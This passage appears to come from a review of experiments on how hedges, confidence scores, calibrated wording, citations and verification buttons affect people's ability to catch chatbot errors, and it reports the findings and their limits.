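Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges where people had no other source to consult. In their puzzle, a human helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI worker which piece to place next. The worker chooses from 24 pieces that the helper cannot see, many of them alike. The researchers showed recordings of these sessions to 210 British adults, who took the helper's role and decided after each placement whether to continue or intervene. The worker had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time.

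Each participant saw one of five versions of the same placements.

| What the helper saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description plus hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description plus the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

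The original messages often only repeated the instruction, so people accepted right and wrong placements at the same rate. Adding a precise description cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. Someone who had asked for a pink spiral and read that the worker had placed a blue one could see the mistake. The worker sounded just as sure as before, so errors can become easier to catch without a change in tone.

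A chatbot can also help users catch errors by including its interpretation of the question in its answer. The answers from the models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely included the assumptions behind them. If a user asks when "the bridge" opened and the chatbot names the bridge in its reply, a user who meant a different one will notice. But naming the bridge doesn't help a user spot a wrong date for the right bridge, because the user has nothing to compare the date with.

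For the third version in the table, the researchers used their answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. People accepted 34% of the hedged errors, compared with 59% when the same placements had only a description. They accepted 74% of the right placements, down from 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With these hedges, people judged the placements about as well as people who could see the board.

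A real chatbot has no answer key, so for the fourth version the researchers asked the model, in a separate request, how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They added a hedge when the model spread its probability widely enough over the pieces. Of the 42 hedges this produced, 29 (69%) were on wrong placements and 13 were on right ones. The next table compares the same placements with and without these hedges.

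| Placement | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the version with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The hedges seem to have reduced acceptance of right placements more than wrong ones, but the evidence is weak. The fall from 87% to 49% is based on 13 placements, and the researchers did not test it separately. The fall from 57% to 41% was not statistically significant, and neither was the overall fall in acceptance of right placements. The study does establish that the model's own hedges were much less useful than hedges on known errors. The gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong placements was 10 points with the model's own hedges and 37 with hedges on known errors.

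A precision of 69% was also only slightly better than chance. About 64% of all the placements in the study were wrong, so random hedges would have landed on errors at about that rate. On these placements, the model's stated belief in the piece it had chosen was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the fourth version was close to a test of random hedging.

Kim and colleagues also added hedges at random, yet their participants kept accepting right answers, most likely because they could look things up. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" and has no way to check can only trust the answer less, whether it is right or wrong. The puzzle study may also overstate the harm, because it counted helpers as not accepting a placement when they asked the worker to verify it. In a live session, many of the right placements they questioned would have gone ahead after a short delay.

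If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, adding hedges on known errors to the descriptions would be worthwhile when *k* was above about 2, and adding the model's own hedges only when *k* was above about 24.

### What people infer from a missing hedge

Once a chatbot hedges some of its answers, people may take the absence of a hedge as a sign that an answer is safe. This is reasonable if the chatbot hedges most of its errors. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The user should think that an unhedged answer has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot actually hedges only 20% of its wrong answers, the chance is nearly 9%. The user will trust the unhedged errors more than if the chatbot had never hedged.

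This could explain why people in the puzzle study accepted 62% of the unhedged errors instead of 56%, but that rise may be chance. If people took silence as assurance, we would expect them to think the worker sounded more sure on those placements than it had without hedges, but they thought it sounded slightly less sure. And when all the hedges were on known errors, acceptance of the remaining errors fell from 51% to 37%.

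Kim and colleagues' results are mixed on this point too. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges. With impersonal hedges, the figure stayed at 67%. Acceptance of unhedged right answers rose slightly, from 88.5% to about 93% and 95% in the two groups that saw hedges. So a missing hedge may reassure people, but seeing hedges elsewhere can also make them more careful in general.

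The danger is greatest when a model stays confident across a whole class of errors. Poelitz and colleagues found that models' confidence fell when an instruction was vague, but hardly fell when they had to choose among pieces that looked alike, even though their error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The models often shifted their confidence to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. A chatbot that confuses two footbridges with similar names could likewise give the wrong date without hedging.

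When the problem lies in the instruction, asking a question is better than hedging, because the user can supply what is missing. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 targeted its questions fairly well, asking about twice as often on instructions that had led the original worker to a wrong piece (22.3%) as on those that had not (11.1%).

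### Confidence scores and labels

A developer could leave the wording alone and display the model's confidence beside the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and the same kind of medical questions that Kim and colleagues used. The answers came from GPT-4o mini and were again right half the time. One group saw no scores. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading that showed the model's uncertainty about each word.

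None of the displays improved people's accuracy. The single score may have led people to accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones, though these changes could be due to chance. The paper gives two slightly different sets of estimates. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 56% in one and from 52% to 55% in the other, while acceptance of right answers fell by about five or six points in both. The shading raised people's overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, which was statistically significant, and they seem to have accepted more right and more wrong answers.

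The researchers suggest that the scores failed partly because models are often overconfident, so a wrong answer can get a high score. The scores for each reasoning step also discouraged checking. People who saw them clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less as well. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarized the key information. Unlike first-person hedges, which had led people to consult other sources, these scores seem to have taken the place of those sources.

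Microsoft's advice to designers gives "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…" as examples of the same technique. The evidence is better for the second, though none of these experiments tested a percentage in the sentence itself. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users. The advice is sound, but it doesn't show how well Microsoft's own products follow it.

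*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which each of 5,151 Americans saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave doses of a blood pressure drug that were several times too high. Many screenshots also included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence.

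People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence sign 3.77 out of 5, and answers with a low-confidence sign 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. Even a sign that was always correct would have changed readers' opinions only slightly. People might pay more attention to such signs in ordinary use, where they could compare answers with high and low confidence. The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show how many people would have acted on the wrong dose.

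People disagree about what "confidence" means, which is part of the difficulty. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, most of them in their teens or twenties. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident chatbot must have "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. A reader like her would see no reason to check a wrong answer that came with a high score.

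### Matching the words to the reader

Readers also interpret hedges differently, so one may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses hedges according to how readers are likely to understand them.

In the version that worked best, the model first answers the same question 20 times, and the program groups the replies by meaning. Suppose 16 of them give 1930 as the year a footbridge opened. The program represents the model's confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Here α is 16 and β is 4. The mean is α / (α + β), or 0.8, and a larger total α + β makes the curve narrower.

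The program then corrects the mean, using questions with known answers. The formula is

corrected mean = σ(*a* × logit(mean) + *b*),

where logit turns a probability into log odds, σ turns log odds back into a probability, and *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the known answers. If the formula lowers 0.8 to 0.6, the program keeps the total at 20, so α becomes 12 and β becomes 8.

Finally, the program compares the corrected curve with the curves for a list of hedging phrases. Each phrase's curve shows how sure different readers think it sounds. The program picks the five phrases with the closest curves, and a second model uses them to rewrite the answer, perhaps as "It probably opened in 1930." The program compares whole curves because two phrases can have the same average meaning while readers agree much more closely about one of them.

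Yeh and colleagues tested the program on five open models and three sets of questions. It reduced the average gap between how sure the answers sounded and how often they were right by 45% to 59%. When they fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the gap still fell by 30% to 62%. That second result is encouraging because Liu and Cohan had found that the phrases models choose for themselves change meaning from one subject to the next.

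They also measured how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. The measure compares the curve before and after readers find out whether the answer was right, then multiplies the change by α + β. An error therefore scores highest when readers agree that it sounded sure. In one comparison, these errors averaged 2.93, while errors that sounded fairly sure to some readers but not to others averaged 0.49.

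The "readers" in these tests were three small language models. The researchers compared the models' judgements with human ratings, but did not test whether people who read the rewritten answers accept fewer errors. The method can't supply information that the model's replies lack. The correction changes how sure the answers sound but normally keeps them in the same order of confidence, so it can't single out a misconception that all 20 replies repeat. Better wording would not have fixed the model's own hedges in the puzzle study either, because the model's stated belief did not separate its errors from its correct placements.

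### Sources and checks

Most chatbots now offer links to outside sources, but people often don't open them. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two thirds of the answers, yet they clicked on a link for only about one third. One explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Checking only titles would not have helped the lawyers in the Mata case, because the invented decisions had plausible titles.

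Links can therefore make an error more convincing. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. Whether citations help probably depends on whether people read the sources. The users Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted quoted passages. These make it quicker to check what a source says, though a chatbot can misquote.

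In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested tools that prompt people to check a chatbot's answers. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The chatbot was either more or less conversational. People got either no checking tool, a small warning icon, an optional button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, or the same kind of button but had to press it before going on.

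According to McVerry, the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check, which nearly half of those given the choice did. These people may have been more sceptical to begin with, and that may explain some of the difference in trust between them and the others. Requiring people to press the button is a better test of the effect of checking, because users don't decide whether to check.

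The experiment used only false answers, so it can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt true ones, which developers need to know too. A button that accurately reports whether evidence supports an answer should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. But if pressing a button marked "verify" mainly reminds people that chatbots make mistakes, it would lower trust in both.

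Checking an answer can also fail to catch an error. Yazan and colleagues found that using traditional web search did not predict accuracy. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. In the study by Kim and colleagues, however, people without a chatbot relied almost entirely on web searches and got about three quarters of their answers right. Searching seems to help when a source settles the question and the user can recognize that it does.

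Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying it or by asking them to commit to their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that this may reduce overreliance but takes effort. Committing first is not enough to protect people. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone gave an answer before hearing from the adviser, and most of those who felt unsure still changed it. Asking people to answer first might work better if the chatbot showed its evidence when it disagreed with them, though that would need testing.

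The effort of checking matters more as chatbots improve, because users must check more answers to find each error. Suppose a required check takes 30 seconds, so checking 1,000 answers takes a little over eight hours. If 100 of them are wrong and the check catches them all, users spend five minutes checking for each error they catch. If only 20 are wrong, they spend 25 minutes. Users with little at stake would soon look for a way to turn the check off.
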